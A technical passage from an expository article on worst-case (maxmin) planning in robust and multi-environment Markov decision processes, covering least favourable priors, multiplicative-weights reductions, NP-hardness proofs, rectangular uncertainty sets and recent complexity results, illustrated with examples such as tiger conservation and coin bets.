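The agent must be free to randomise; otherwise, the best guarantee in the button example is 3.84, well below the lowest Bayes value. An infinite set of environments must also be compact, which for transition probabilities means the set includes its boundary. Grand-Clément shows that, with discounting, the space of policies is compact and the value varies continuously with the policy and the transition probabilities. Standard extensions of von Neumann's theorem then apply, as long as nature may use any prior over the set. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave open whether the equality still holds when nature must choose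 from a limited family, such as the Dirichlet priors that Bayesian planners often place on transition probabilities.

Any maxmin policy is Bayes-optimal for the least favourable prior. No policy can earn more than the maxmin value on average under that prior, and a maxmin policy earns at least that much in every environment, so it also does so on average. An observer who sees only the agent's behaviour on one such problem therefore can't tell a maxmin agent from a Bayesian with an unusual prior.

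The converse fails, because pressing the left button first is a best reply to the even prior but guarantees only 3.84. As Kleine Buening and colleagues stress, the least favourable prior tends to be one for which two or more policies are Bayes-optimal, and the maxmin policy is a particular mixture of them. A planner that found this prior and then computed only one Bayes-optimal policy for it could therefore guarantee less than the maxmin value.

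A maxmin policy can also be a poor choice. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) describes two actions that lead to a rewarding state with probabilities $\xi$ and $2\xi$, where $\xi$ may be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case $\xi$ is zero and every policy earns nothing, so every policy is maxmin, even though the second action is better for every other value of $\xi$.

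### Finding the mixture with a Bayesian planner

Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, give a general procedure for turning a Bayesian optimiser into a worst-case one. Applied to policies and a list of $N$ environments, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it works as follows:

1. Give every environment the same weight.
2. Treat the weights as a prior and ask a Bayesian planner for the best policy.
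3. Multiply each environment's weight by $e^{-\eta V}$, where $V$ is that policy's value in the environment and $\eta$ is a step size, then rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
4. After $T$ rounds of steps 2 and 3, pick one of the $T$ policies at random and follow it for the whole run.

Environments in which the agent did well lose weight, so the others count for more in the next round of planning. This update rule is called multiplicative weights.

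*Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2014) gives the example of a therapy that must work for two populations of patients whom doctors cannot tell apart. Suppose there are three treatments. Treatment A succeeds with probability 0.9 in population 1 and 0.3 in population 2, treatment B with probabilities 0.2 and 0.6, and treatment C with probability 0.45 in both. The table shows the first six rounds with $\eta = 1$.

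| Round | Weight of population 1 | Value of A | Value of B | Planner's choice | Average success so far, populations 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.400 | A | 0.90, 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.354 | 0.513 | 0.458 | A | 0.90, 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.231 | 0.439 | 0.507 | B | 0.67, 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.310 | 0.486 | 0.476 | A | 0.73, 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.198 | 0.419 | 0.521 | B | 0.62, 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.269 | 0.461 | 0.492 | B | 0.55, 0.45 |

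In round 7 the weight returns to 0.354, and from then on the choices from rounds 2 to 6 repeat. Two of every five choices are A. A mixture with exactly that share of A succeeds with probability 0.48 in both populations, which is the maxmin value and is higher than the 0.45 that C guarantees. After 101 rounds the procedure's mixture guarantees 0.478. The least favourable prior gives population 1 a weight of 0.3, at which A and B both succeed with probability 0.48. The weights in the table oscillate around 0.3.

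The proof that this always works is short. Call the maxmin value $v$. In every round the planner's policy earns at least $v$ on average under the current weights, because the maxmin policy would earn at least that much and the planner does no worse. With a suitable step size, multiplicative weights also guarantee that these weighted earnings, averaged over the rounds, exceed the mixture's value in its worst environment by at most $\sqrt{2\ln N/T}$. The mixture therefore guarantees at least $v - \sqrt{2\ln N/T}$. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the maxmin value, the procedure needs about

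$$T = \frac{2\ln N}{\varepsilon^2}$$

calls to the Bayesian planner. For a thousand environments and a tolerance of 0.05 that is about 5,500 calls, and for a million environments about 11,000. The same argument, with $\varepsilon$ shrinking to zero, gives another proof of the minimax theorem for finite lists.

An infra-Bayesian agent with a prior over several sets can also use the procedure. Merging ten hypotheses of a hundred environments each into a single set would mean considering all $10^{20}$ ways of choosing one environment from each. The procedure can instead keep separate weights within each hypothesis and multiply them by the hypothesis's prior probability before calling the planner. That takes only a thousand weights, and the bound on the number of calls depends on the size of the largest hypothesis, which is a hundred environments here.

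Kleine Buening and colleagues search for the least favourable prior by cutting planes, which is faster for short lists and high accuracy. Each call to the planner, at a prior near the centre of the remaining region, rules out at least about a third of that region. With 16 environments, getting within 0.01 of the lowest Bayes value takes roughly 170 calls, compared with a bound of about 55,000 for multiplicative weights. The number of calls grows in proportion to $N$, while the bound for multiplicative weights grows with the logarithm of $N$, so the advantage disappears for long lists. In tests with 16 randomly generated MDPs and five steps, the resulting policies had much smaller worst-case regret than the Bayes-optimal policy for a uniform prior.

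These methods output a randomised policy, but sometimes an operator wants a deterministic one. Chen and colleagues prove that finding the best single solution is NP-hard in general, even with an exact Bayesian optimiser and a list of moderate length.

### Long lists and imperfect planners

The number of planner calls grows slowly with $N$, but the procedure also has to store and update $N$ weights, and the planner has to handle a prior over $N$ environments. This becomes impossible when the list of environments is exponentially long.

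Androulakis and Dimitrakakis (2014), in *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret*, suggest covering an infinite set of MDPs with a finite grid. If every MDP in the set is within $\varepsilon$ of a grid point, the error in value is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. If the discount factor is 0.95 and the most an agent can earn is 20, limiting this error to 1 requires $\varepsilon = 0.0025$. One unknown probability then takes about 200 grid points, and ten independent ones take about $10^{23}$. Few planner calls would suffice, because their number depends on the logarithm of the grid size, which is only about 53, but no computer could store a weight for every grid point.

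Androulakis and Dimitrakakis also study the reverse arrangement, in which the agent keeps weights on its policies and nature replies with the worst environment. This requires a list of policies instead of a list of environments. With two actions, two observations and five turns, there are already about two billion deterministic policies.

The reduction's guarantee also depends on the planner. According to Chen and colleagues, if the planner always comes within a known margin of the optimum, the final guarantee weakens by only that margin. Sampling-based planners such as BAMCP have no such margin after a finite number of simulations, so a maxmin agent built on one would have no guarantee either.

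If the set may contain arbitrary environments, exact maxmin planning is at least as hard as Bayesian planning. A latent MDP, which draws one MDP from a list at the start and keeps it, is a single environment, and a program can quickly compute its probabilities by averaging over the current belief. If the agent's set contains only this environment, the maxmin policy is the Bayes-optimal policy for the prior over the list. A fast maxmin planner would therefore also be a fast Bayesian planner, which is very unlikely to exist because planning in latent MDPs is PSPACE-hard.

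### Hardness for finite lists of MDPs

This argument relies on an environment whose state is partly hidden from the agent. If every environment on the list is an MDP with a fully visible state, planning for a list of length one is easy, so any hardness must come from the agent's uncertainty about which MDP it is in.

The logic problem 3-SAT shows how quickly this happens. Each clause names three variables and a required value, true or false, for each, and it holds if at least one of them has its required value. We can build one MDP for each clause, in which the agent sets the problem's variables one after another. As soon as the clause holds, the agent earns one unit and the run ends. Until then the agent sees only which variable comes next, so a deterministic policy is an assignment of values to the variables.

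If some assignment satisfies every clause, the maxmin value is 1. If no assignment satisfies more than a fraction $f$ of the clauses, no policy earns more than $f$ on average under a uniform prior, so the maxmin value is at most $f$. Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that distinguishing these cases is NP-hard even when $f$ is barely above 7/8. Approximating the maxmin value closely enough to distinguish them is therefore NP-hard when the list can be as long as the number of clauses. The Bayesian problem with a uniform prior is just as hard on the same MDPs.

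Operations researchers study latent MDPs, the Bayesian version of this problem, under the name multi-model MDPs. Solving them is NP-hard, a result that *Policy Based Branch and Bound* (Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton, 2021) credits to Steimle and co-authors for finite horizons and to Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch for infinite horizons. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) traces a proof of NP-hardness with only two models to Le Tallec in 2007, and notes that researchers have reintroduced these MDPs several times under different names.

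Raskin and Sankur study the worst-case version, which they call a multiple-environment MDP. They prove that it is NP-hard with two environments, even when the agent never visits a state twice before the run ends. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether whole numbers $v_1, \dots, v_n$ can be split into two groups with equal products. The agent passes through $n$ states and chooses one of two actions in each. In environment 1, the first action at state $i$ ends the run in success with probability $1 - 1/v_i$, and the second only moves the agent on. In environment 2, the actions swap roles. The agent fails if it passes all $n$ states without success.

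Under any deterministic policy, the failure probabilities in the two environments multiply to $W = 1/(v_1 v_2 \cdots v_n)$, so the larger one is at least $\sqrt{W}$. It equals $\sqrt{W}$ only if the numbers split into two groups with equal products. The numbers 2, 3, 4 and 6 split into 2 × 6 and 3 × 4, so the agent can fail with probability 1/12 in both environments. The numbers 2, 3 and 5 have no such split, but the agent can randomise between two policies to bring the failure probability down to 0.1833 in both environments, just above the bound of 0.1826.

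The difference in that example is less than a thousandth, and it can be far smaller for longer lists. Raskin and Sankur prove that approximation is also hard, but only for tolerances below a quarter of $\sqrt{W}$. With fifty numbers of about ten, that tolerance is below $10^{-25}$. A planner that can tolerate an error of 0.01 doesn't have this problem.

With two environments, a belief is a single number between 0 and 1, and a Bayesian planner can round it to a grid. If total reward lies between 0 and 1, rounding to a spacing of $\delta$ adds an error of at most $\delta$ per step, so 10,000 grid points are enough to compute the value of a 100-step problem to within 0.01. Multiplicative weights can turn this planner into a maxmin planner. With $N$ environments, however, the grid has $N-1$ dimensions, and the number of points grows exponentially with $N$.

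Results for runs of unlimited length show a similar pattern. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) studies goals such as eventually reaching a target. It gives the example of a deck with one card missing. The agent may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as it likes before guessing which card is missing. Once it has seen all 51 remaining cards, which takes about 230 draws on average, it can guess correctly with certainty. If the deck instead has a duplicate card added, the agent can only count how often each card appears, so its chance of guessing correctly approaches 1 but never reaches it.

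Chatterjee and colleagues prove that deciding whether an agent can get arbitrarily close to certain success in every environment is PSPACE-complete when the number of environments is unlimited, and takes polynomial time when that number is fixed. They also give a procedure that approximates the best worst-case probability of success to any accuracy. The corresponding problem for POMDPs is undecidable, so the restriction to a finite list of fully visible MDPs matters. The approximation procedure needs doubly exponential memory, which a newer procedure reduces to a single exponential by using the link between the worst-case value and the lowest Bayes value.

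### Hardness for convex sets

Adding mixtures to a list of environments leaves the maxmin value unchanged if a mixture means drawing one environment at the start and keeping it. Work on robust MDPs usually averages the transition probabilities instead, which can change the value. In the button example, each button in the averaged MDP works with probability 1/2, independently on every press. An agent has nothing to learn in that environment, and adding it to the set lowers the maxmin value from 4.29 to 2.37.

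Convexity in this second sense does not make planning easy. Abate and colleagues cite a 2013 proof by Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem that computing an optimal robust policy is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, even convex ones. Grand-Clément presents a proof, adapted from Joel Goh and co-authors, in which the agent has no decisions to make, so all the difficulty is in finding the worst environment.

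The proof uses a map of towns joined by one-way roads. A traveller starts at home and moves at random along the roads. Nature chooses the probability of each road so that the probabilities on the roads into each town add up to one, as do those on the roads out of it. The allowed choices form a convex set described by a short list of linear constraints. The agent earns one unit whenever the traveller is at home, so the worst case for the agent is the choice that keeps the traveller away for as long as possible.

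With $n$ towns, the condition on arrivals limits the traveller's average time to return home to at most $n$ steps. Because of discounting, the agent's total is lowest, at $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, when every return takes exactly $n$ steps. Nature can achieve this only if there is a round trip that visits every town exactly once. With ten towns and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's worst-case total is 1.535 if such a trip exists and higher if it doesn't. Deciding whether a map has such a trip is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard.

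For a list of MDPs, by contrast, a planner can find the worst case of a simple fixed policy by evaluating it in each MDP. The convex set of road probabilities has a short description, but it can have exponentially many corners, including one for each way of assigning every town a different successor along the roads. Even with a perfect Bayesian planner as a subroutine, a maxmin planner would still have to find the worst corner.

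### Why working backwards fails

A planner in a known MDP can work backwards from the last step, which is called dynamic programming. The natural worst-case version takes the minimum over the set of environments separately in each state. This fails when one unknown quantity affects several states, because the quantity must have the same value in all of them, but separate minimums can assume different values.

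Suppose an agent may bet a dollar on heads and afterwards, with the same coin, a dollar on tails. It gets a 50-cent bonus for making both bets. The chance of heads $p$ is between 0.4 and 0.8. The bets have expected values of $2p - 1$ and $1 - 2p$ dollars, which cancel for every $p$, so making both is worth 50 cents in every environment.

An agent that works backwards reaches a different conclusion. At the second bet, the worst case is $p = 0.8$, where betting on tails and collecting the bonus is worth −10 cents, so the agent plans to refuse. At the first bet, the worst case is $p = 0.4$, where betting on heads is worth −20 cents, so it refuses that too and earns nothing. The agent assumed a different $p$ for each bet, although $p$ is the same for both bets in every environment in the set.

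The same thing happens to an agent that makes the right plan and then reconsiders it halfway. After making the first bet, it judges the second by that bet's worst case alone, and so abandons the hedge that made the whole plan safe. Infra-Bayesian updating is designed to prevent this. The scale of an a-measure records how likely an environment made the observed history, and its offset records what the policy earns in that environment in the other possible histories.

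A fixed environment also links outcomes at different times. In the button example, the agent learns everything about later presses from the result of the first, so the best policy depends on the history even though the current state is always visible. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) makes a related point about the Bayesian version: each model assigns a value to every state, but none of these is the state's value to an agent that doesn't know the model. A Bayesian planner can still use dynamic programming if it adds its belief about the model to the state. A maxmin planner has no single prior from which to compute that belief until it has found the least favourable one.

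Grand-Clément proves that, for a compact convex set of transition probabilities, the state-by-state method gives the correct maxmin value for every choice of rewards, starting state and discount factor if and only if the set is rectangular. In a rectangular set, nature can choose separately for each state. For other sets, the method may still give the right answer for particular rewards, but a planner cannot rely on it. Some sets that link the states in a limited way still permit weaker forms of dynamic programming, according to *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*.

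## Finite-state models in which the worst case can be found state by state

When nature's choices in different states are independent, an agent can plan for the worst case almost as it would plan in a single known MDP. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published the theory of these rectangular robust MDPs in 2005, although Grand-Clément credits Satia and Lave with the first paper on robust MDPs, in 1973.

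In the 2005 version, each pair of a state $s$ and an action $a$ has its own set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible distributions over the next state. Nature may pick any member of each set, regardless of its picks for other state-action pairs. Infra-Bayesian writers call such a model a crisp supra-MDP. Each $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is a credal set, and "crisp" means its members are ordinary probability distributions, without the scales and offsets of a-measures.

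### The backward recursion

Let $V_n(s)$ be the best worst-case value that an agent can guarantee from state $s$ with $n$ steps left, and let $V_0(s) = 0$. Then

$$V_n(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, V_{n-1}(s') \Big].$$

The only change from the Bellman equation for a known MDP is the minimum inside the brackets. Working backwards failed in the double bet on one coin because the two minimums assumed different chances of heads. It can't fail that way here, because the set contains an environment for every combination of nature's picks, including the one that is worst in every state at once.

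The extra work is finding the minimum for each state and action. In a known MDP, the planner computes one expected value for each pair, using one multiplication per possible next state. If $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ consists of $k$ listed distributions and their mixtures, the minimum always occurs at one of the $k$, so the planner computes $k$ expected values instead of one.

Other sets have too many corners to list. Suppose there are twenty possible next states, and each probability may differ from its estimate by the same small amount. The resulting set has 184,756 corners, but a planner can find the worst one by sorting the next states by value and shifting probability from the best to the worst as far as the limits allow. For example, if the next state is worth 10, 5 or 0, with estimated probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each estimate may be off by 0.1, then in the worst case 0.1 of the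 probability moves from the best state to the worst, and the expected value falls from 6.5 to 5.5.

With $S$ possible next states, this takes about $S \log S$ operations, most of them for sorting. Since every state and action uses the same values $V_{n-1}$, the planner can sort them once per step and reuse the order. With 1,000 states and ten actions, planning in a known MDP takes ten million multiplications per step, and the robust version takes a few times as much work.

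For an endless discounted run, the planner uses value iteration: it includes the discount factor $\gamma$ in the recursion and repeats it until the values converge. Each repetition multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$, so the bound on the number of repetitions is the same as for a known MDP.

### Protecting a tiger population

A conservation group looks after a local population of Sumatran tigers, which is either extant or extinct. Each year the group either pays for anti-poaching patrols or does nothing. With patrols, the probability of extinction that year is 0.06. Without them, it depends on how well connected the subpopulations are. The group's best estimates are 0.2 if connectivity is 25% and 0.08 if it is 50%. But connectivity is hard to measure and changes with the supply of prey, so the model gives only an interval for this probability, from 0.08 to 0.2.

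Suppose each year of extinction adds a loss of 1 and each year of patrols adds a loss of 0.1. Because these are losses, the agent minimises and nature maximises. Over a single transition, patrols give a loss of 0.1 + 0.06 = 0.16. Doing nothing gives a loss of 0.2 in the worst case and 0.14 at the midpoint of the interval. A minimax agent chooses patrols, while an agent that takes the midpoint as the true risk does nothing. The calculation has to include the current year's loss, which corresponds to $R(s,a)$ in the recursion. An agent that left it out would compare 0.06 with 0.2 and ignore the loss from patrolling.

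Over two transitions, extinction in the first year carries a loss of 2 because it lasts for two years. If the tigers survive the first year, the recursion uses the one-transition results. For the minimax agent, patrolling in the first year therefore gives a loss of 0.1 + 0.06 × 2 + 0.94 × 0.16, or about 0.37.

| Transitions left | Planning rule | Cost of patrols | Cost of doing nothing | Choice |
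|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worst case | 0.16 | 0.20 | Patrols |
| 1 | Midpoint | 0.16 | 0.14 | Nothing |
| 2 | Worst case | 0.37 | 0.53 | Patrols |
| 2 | Midpoint | 0.35 | 0.40 | Patrols |

With two transitions left, the rules give the same choice. Over an endless run with a discount factor of 0.9, the interval doesn't affect the choice, because patrolling every year costs 4.16 in total, while never patrolling costs 4.19 even if the risk is always at its lowest value of 0.08. Pessimism changes the group's decision only when the two options are close in cost.

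### A game against nature

A rectangular robust MDP is equivalent to a zero-sum stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. The players are the agent and nature, and nature loses whatever the agent earns. In state $s$ the agent picks an action $a$, nature then picks a distribution from $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$, and the next state is drawn at random from that distribution. In the tiger game, nature sets the year's connectivity after seeing whether the group has paid for patrols.

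Grand-Clément points out that in a game, nature may randomise and respond to everything that has happened, whereas in the standard robust MDP it fixes all the probabilities before the run begins. With discounting and compact sets, this difference does not affect the value, and both players have optimal strategies that are deterministic and depend only on the current position. The equivalence lets researchers apply results about stochastic games, some from the 1950s, to robust MDPs.

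A policy is stationary if it depends only on the current state. The agent only needs to consider stationary policies. If an agent following any policy switches, at some step, to whichever policy has the best worst case from the state it has just reached, the worst-case value can't fall, because nature's options from that state onwards are the same whatever happened before. Switching this way at every step gives a stationary policy that is at least as good as the original.

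An agent therefore has no use for memory within a rectangular hypothesis, though an infra-Bayesian agent can still learn which of its hypotheses is true. In the button example, learning the assignment from the first press was useful only because nature could not change it afterwards. An advantage of this lack of memory is that the guarantee holds even if the probabilities drift over time, so the tiger group's guarantee doesn't depend on connectivity staying the same from year to year.

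A weaker kind of rectangularity requires independence only between states. Nature picks the distributions for all the actions in a state together, before it sees which action the agent takes. Nature and the agent in effect move simultaneously, as in rock-paper-scissors, and the agent may need to randomise. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and two actions in which the best policy takes one of the actions with probability $\sqrt{3} - 1$, about 0.73. If the set is also convex, a stationary policy is still optimal and the backward recursion still works, but the planner has to solve a small game in every state.

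### Merging the states of a large model

A robust MDP can also serve as a simplified version of an ordinary MDP that is too large to solve. The designer sorts the large model's states into groups and treats each group as one state. For each original state in a group $s$, the designer adds up the probabilities that action $a$ leads to each group. The set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ consists of all mixtures of the resulting distributions.

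The tiger model could arise this way. Suppose a more detailed model has separate states for a well-connected population, with a risk of 0.08 when the group does nothing, and a poorly connected one, with a risk of 0.2. Merging these states produces the interval from 0.08 to 0.2. A group that could see the connectivity would run patrols only when it was poor. A group using the merged model runs patrols in both cases, so when connectivity is good, its loss over one transition is 0.16 instead of 0.08.

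The guarantee from the small model holds in the large one because the large model is among the environments that the small one allows. The original state behind a merged state may depend on the whole history, but nature can also choose its distribution based on the history. An ordinary MDP built by averaging the original states would have no such guarantee, since its probabilities could be wrong in every state.

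If a designer merges a million states into a hundred, each new state replaces 10,000 old ones on average, and its set may have up to 10,000 corners for each action. The designer can replace this set with a larger one defined by probability intervals, which is easier to handle. The guarantee still holds but may be weaker. If the groups are very crude, the intervals may stretch from 0 to 1 and the guarantee may be useless.

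### Hypotheses that need a hidden state

The recursion requires the agent to know the current state, which it can sometimes work out from its history. With the lever that is certain to pay out unless the bird stepped on it last time, the bird only has to remember whether it did. A model is called a regular decision process if the previous state, the action and the new observation always determine the new state. Planning in such a model works as if the agent could see the state.

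Any infra-Bayesian hypothesis that consists of a set of environments can be turned into a state model, but part of the state is usually hidden. The result is a supra-POMDP, a POMDP whose probabilities may be known only up to a credal set. Each of its states is a pair $(\mu, h)$, where $\mu$ is an environment and $h$ is the history so far. The model works as follows:

1. Nature picks any probability distribution over the environments in the set, and chance draws $\mu$ from it. The history starts empty.
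2. The agent takes an action $a$, and chance draws an observation $o$ with probability $\mu(o \mid h,a)$.
3. The state becomes $(\mu, hao)$. The agent sees $o$ but not $\mu$.

Nature makes its only choice at the start, and everything afterwards follows ordinary probability rules. Turning this model back into a set of environments gives the original hypothesis, apart from mixtures and boundary points that don't affect the worst case.

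The construction shows that supra-POMDPs are general enough for infra-Bayesian agents, but it doesn't make planning faster. It needs a separate state $(\mu, h)$ for each environment $\mu$ and possible history $h$, and the set may contain infinitely many environments. The agent also can't find the worst case separately for each state, because it must choose the same action in all environments consistent with what it has seen. Ordinary POMDPs are a special case, so finite-horizon planning in supra-POMDPs is PSPACE-hard.

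### Exact solutions and the results of 2026

Value iteration approximates the worst-case value of a rectangular model, but it may never reach the exact value. Until 2026, it was largely unknown whether an efficient algorithm could compute the exact value. Researchers look in particular for strongly polynomial algorithms, whose number of arithmetic operations depends only on the model's size (such as its numbers of states and actions) and not on how many digits the probabilities have.

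In 2011 Yinyu Ye proved that policy iteration is strongly polynomial for ordinary MDPs with a fixed discount factor. Policy iteration computes the value of the current policy, switches to any actions that look better given those values, and repeats until nothing changes. The robust version has an inner loop, because computing the value of a policy requires finding the worst allowed distribution in each state. The planner starts with any allowed distributions, solves a system of linear equations for the resulting values, replaces each distribution with the worst one given those values, and repeats.

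*Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_{\infty}$ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) proves that policy iteration is strongly polynomial for $L_\infty$ sets when the discount factor is fixed. In an $L_\infty$ set, each probability may differ from its estimate by at most a fixed amount. Policy iteration was already known to be strongly polynomial for stochastic games with a short list of moves in each position, but an $L_\infty$ set would need a separate move for each of its corners, which can make the list long.

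The proof instead measures the planner's progress by the amounts of probability that nature shifts between states. It relies on the fact that the totals formed by adding and subtracting numbers from a fixed list have only a limited number of different orders of magnitude. For instance, 1 and 1,000 can form totals of size 1, 999, 1,000 and 1,001, and the last three are about equally large. This limits how many times the planner's remaining error can drop to a smaller order of magnitude before it reaches zero. Shortly afterwards, Aletheia, an AI mathematics agent at Google DeepMind, independently found a stronger version of the theorem behind this fact.

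A second paper separates the two loops. Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets*, show that for any compact sets, with $n$ states and $m$ actions, the outer loop ends after a number of rounds proportional to at most

$$nm\,\frac{\log(1-\gamma)}{\log \gamma}.$$

The fraction is about 58 for a discount factor of 0.95, about 460 for 0.99 and about 6,900 for 0.999, so the bound is much weaker for agents that plan far ahead. For the inner loop, they prove a strongly polynomial bound for $L_1$ sets, which limit the total change across all the next states, and improve the earlier bound for $L_\infty$ sets by a factor of $n$. They measure progress by comparing nature's current distributions with its optimal ones. This rules out whole regions of a set at a time, so the bounds don't depend on the number of corners.

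Sets with curved boundaries are harder to handle exactly. An $L_2$ set is a ball around the estimate, and nature's worst choice in it lowers the expected value by an amount that involves a square root. With several uncertain states, checking whether the worst-case value passes a threshold can require comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number. The sum $\sqrt{11} + \sqrt{59} \approx 10.998$ is easy to distinguish from 11, but longer sums can be much closer to a whole number, so the comparison can take many more digits. Asadi and colleagues describe this comparison as an open problem since 1976, with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

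They prove that for every whole number $p > 1$, the exact threshold question for $L_p$ sets is at least as hard as the same comparison with $p$-th roots. The worst case in an $L_p$ ball involves roots of order $p/(p-1)$, so they also prove that the comparison problems for the two kinds of root are equivalent. They then express the conditions for the worst case as polynomial equations and inequalities, which shows that the question is no harder than deciding whether such a system has a real solution. Value iteration can still approximate the answer.

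Linear programming is another way to compute the exact value. It finds the best point in a region defined by linear constraints, which is always convex. In an ordinary MDP, the optimal values are the smallest numbers for which $V(s)$ is at least $R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) V(s')$ for every state and action. In a robust MDP, $V(s)$ only has to be at least the smallest of several such expressions for each action. A point can satisfy this by meeting the bound for any one of them, so the region need not be convex. Grand-Clément gives an exact linear program, but it has a separate group of variables for every deterministic policy, so ten states and four actions require over a million groups.

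In *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Zhong and Ye (2026) constructed a much smaller linear program by writing a fixed sequence of policy-iteration steps as constraints. Its size is polynomial when the discount factor is fixed, and its solutions give the exact worst-case value and all the stationary optimal policies. The construction covers any sets described by linear constraints with rational coefficients, and it allows uncertain rewards as well.

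Zhong and Ye also bound the running time of robust policy iteration itself. With $S$ states, $A$ pairs of states and actions, and a fixed discount factor, the number of operations is proportional to at most

$$(A-S+1)\big[(1+G)(S^3 + C_{\text{in}}) + C_{\text{out}}\big].$$

Here $G$ controls how many rounds the inner loop needs, and $S^3$ is the time needed to solve the linear equations in each round. $C_{\text{in}}$ and $C_{\text{out}}$ are the times needed to find nature's worst distributions for one action per state and for all actions. By bounding these quantities, Zhong and Ye improve the running times for $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ sets and obtain strongly polynomial algorithms for arbitrary intervals and for Wasserstein sets, which limit how much probability moves between states, weighted by distance.

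They also show why a result for all sets with linear constraints would be hard to prove. Any linear program can be converted into a robust MDP of this kind, even with a fixed discount factor. A strongly polynomial algorithm for all such MDPs would therefore give one for linear programming, and whether one exists is the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of open problems. Under the weaker rectangularity that separates only states, the optimal value can be irrational even if every number in the model is rational, so no linear program with rational coefficients could produce it.

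| Task | Ordinary MDP | Robust MDP with a separate set for each state and action |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate value, fixed discount factor | Value iteration | Value iteration with the same bound on repetitions, plus a worst-case step |
| Exact value, fixed discount factor | Strongly polynomial | Strongly polynomial for $L_1$, $L_\infty$, interval and Wasserstein sets; polynomial for all sets with linear constraints; at least as hard as comparing sums of roots for $L_p$ sets with whole $p > 1$ |
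| Exact value, discount factor part of the input | Polynomial, by linear programming | A polynomial algorithm would also solve parity games |

In a parity game, two players move a token around a network of numbered points forever, and the winner depends on whether the largest number that keeps recurring is even or odd. Zhong and Ye call finding a polynomial-time algorithm for these games a long-standing open problem. The robust version may therefore be harder than the ordinary one when the discount factor can be arbitrarily close to 1. For a fixed discount factor and the most common sets, worst-case planning still takes polynomial time, but planning with a prior over a list of MDPs is NP-hard even when the list has only two.

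### Why rectangular policies are over-cautious

Rectangular models are easier to solve because they let nature combine worst cases that may never occur together. In the button example, letting nature rewire the buttons before every press lowers the guarantee as much as averaging the two environments did. If each button has its own set of possible outcomes, nature can make any button fail when the agent presses it, so the guarantee falls to zero.

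Grand-Clément gives an example in which two states depend on the same unknown probability $p$, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent starts in either state with equal chance. In the first state it earns $1-p$ on average, and in the second it can accept or refuse a bet worth $2p-1$ on average. If the agent accepts the bet half the time, the effects of $p$ cancel and it earns 0.25 on average for every $p$. A rectangular model lets $p$ be 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, so the agent refuses the bet and its guaranteed average is 0.

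Grand-Clément also proves that when nature can choose again at every step, separately for each state and action, any compact set of transition probabilities gives the same worst-case value as the smallest rectangular set containing it. An agent that uses a rectangular set for a fixed unknown quantity therefore plans as if that quantity could change at any step. This matters when a value that is bad in one state is good in another, but not for the tigers, because low connectivity is the worst case every year.

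Sets built from data can also make an agent over-cautious. Suppose an agent estimates twenty probabilities from separate samples and gives each a 95% confidence interval. The chance that all twenty true values lie beyond the pessimistic ends of their intervals is about $10^{-32}$, but a rectangular planner prepares for the case where all twenty are at those ends.

A larger rectangular set still gives a valid guarantee, but the agent may lose reward that a less cautious policy could have earned. Some non-rectangular sets avoid part of this loss, and Grand-Clément describes three families that are tractable under additional assumptions. In one, called "lightning does not strike twice", the probabilities can differ from their estimates in only a limited number of states.

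## Learning when the set itself is unknown

An agent with several set-valued hypotheses must plan and also learn, by acting, which of them is true. For robust MDPs, the algorithms that need the least data take far too long to run, and the fast ones need more data.

### The protocol

Appel and Kosoy describe learning as a repeated exchange between an agent and nature. A hypothesis $M$ assigns to each action $a$ a credal set $M(a)$ of distributions over outcomes. If $M$ is true, each round goes as follows:

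1. The agent chooses an action $a$.
2. Nature chooses any distribution from $M(a)$. Its choice may depend on the action and on everything that happened in earlier rounds.
3. Chance draws an outcome $o$ from that distribution, and the agent receives a reward $r(a,o)$ between 0 and 1.

The agent sees the outcome but not the distribution. Let $f^M(a)$ be the lower expectation of the reward for action $a$ under $M$. The maximin regret after $T$ rounds is then

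$$T\max_a f^M(a) - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_t,o_t)\Big],$$

and a bound on it must hold for every way in which nature could play within $M$. A "round" can also be a whole episode of many steps. In that case the action is the agent's policy for the episode, and the outcome is the full sequence of states, actions and rewards.

Suppose one slot machine is known to pay one unit half the time. According to one hypothesis, a second machine pays at least 60% of the time, and according to a weaker one, at least 20%. Only the weaker hypothesis is true, but the second machine pays 70% of the time for 1,000 rounds before dropping to 20%. After those 1,000 rounds, an agent that relied on the stronger hypothesis is about 200 units ahead of its benchmark, which is half a unit per round. It then loses 0.3 units per round relative to the benchmark, so the lead would last another 667 rounds, and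 a few dozen are enough to show that the stronger hypothesis is false. The agent therefore doesn't have to identify the true set, as long as it stops relying on a guarantee soon after the guarantee fails.

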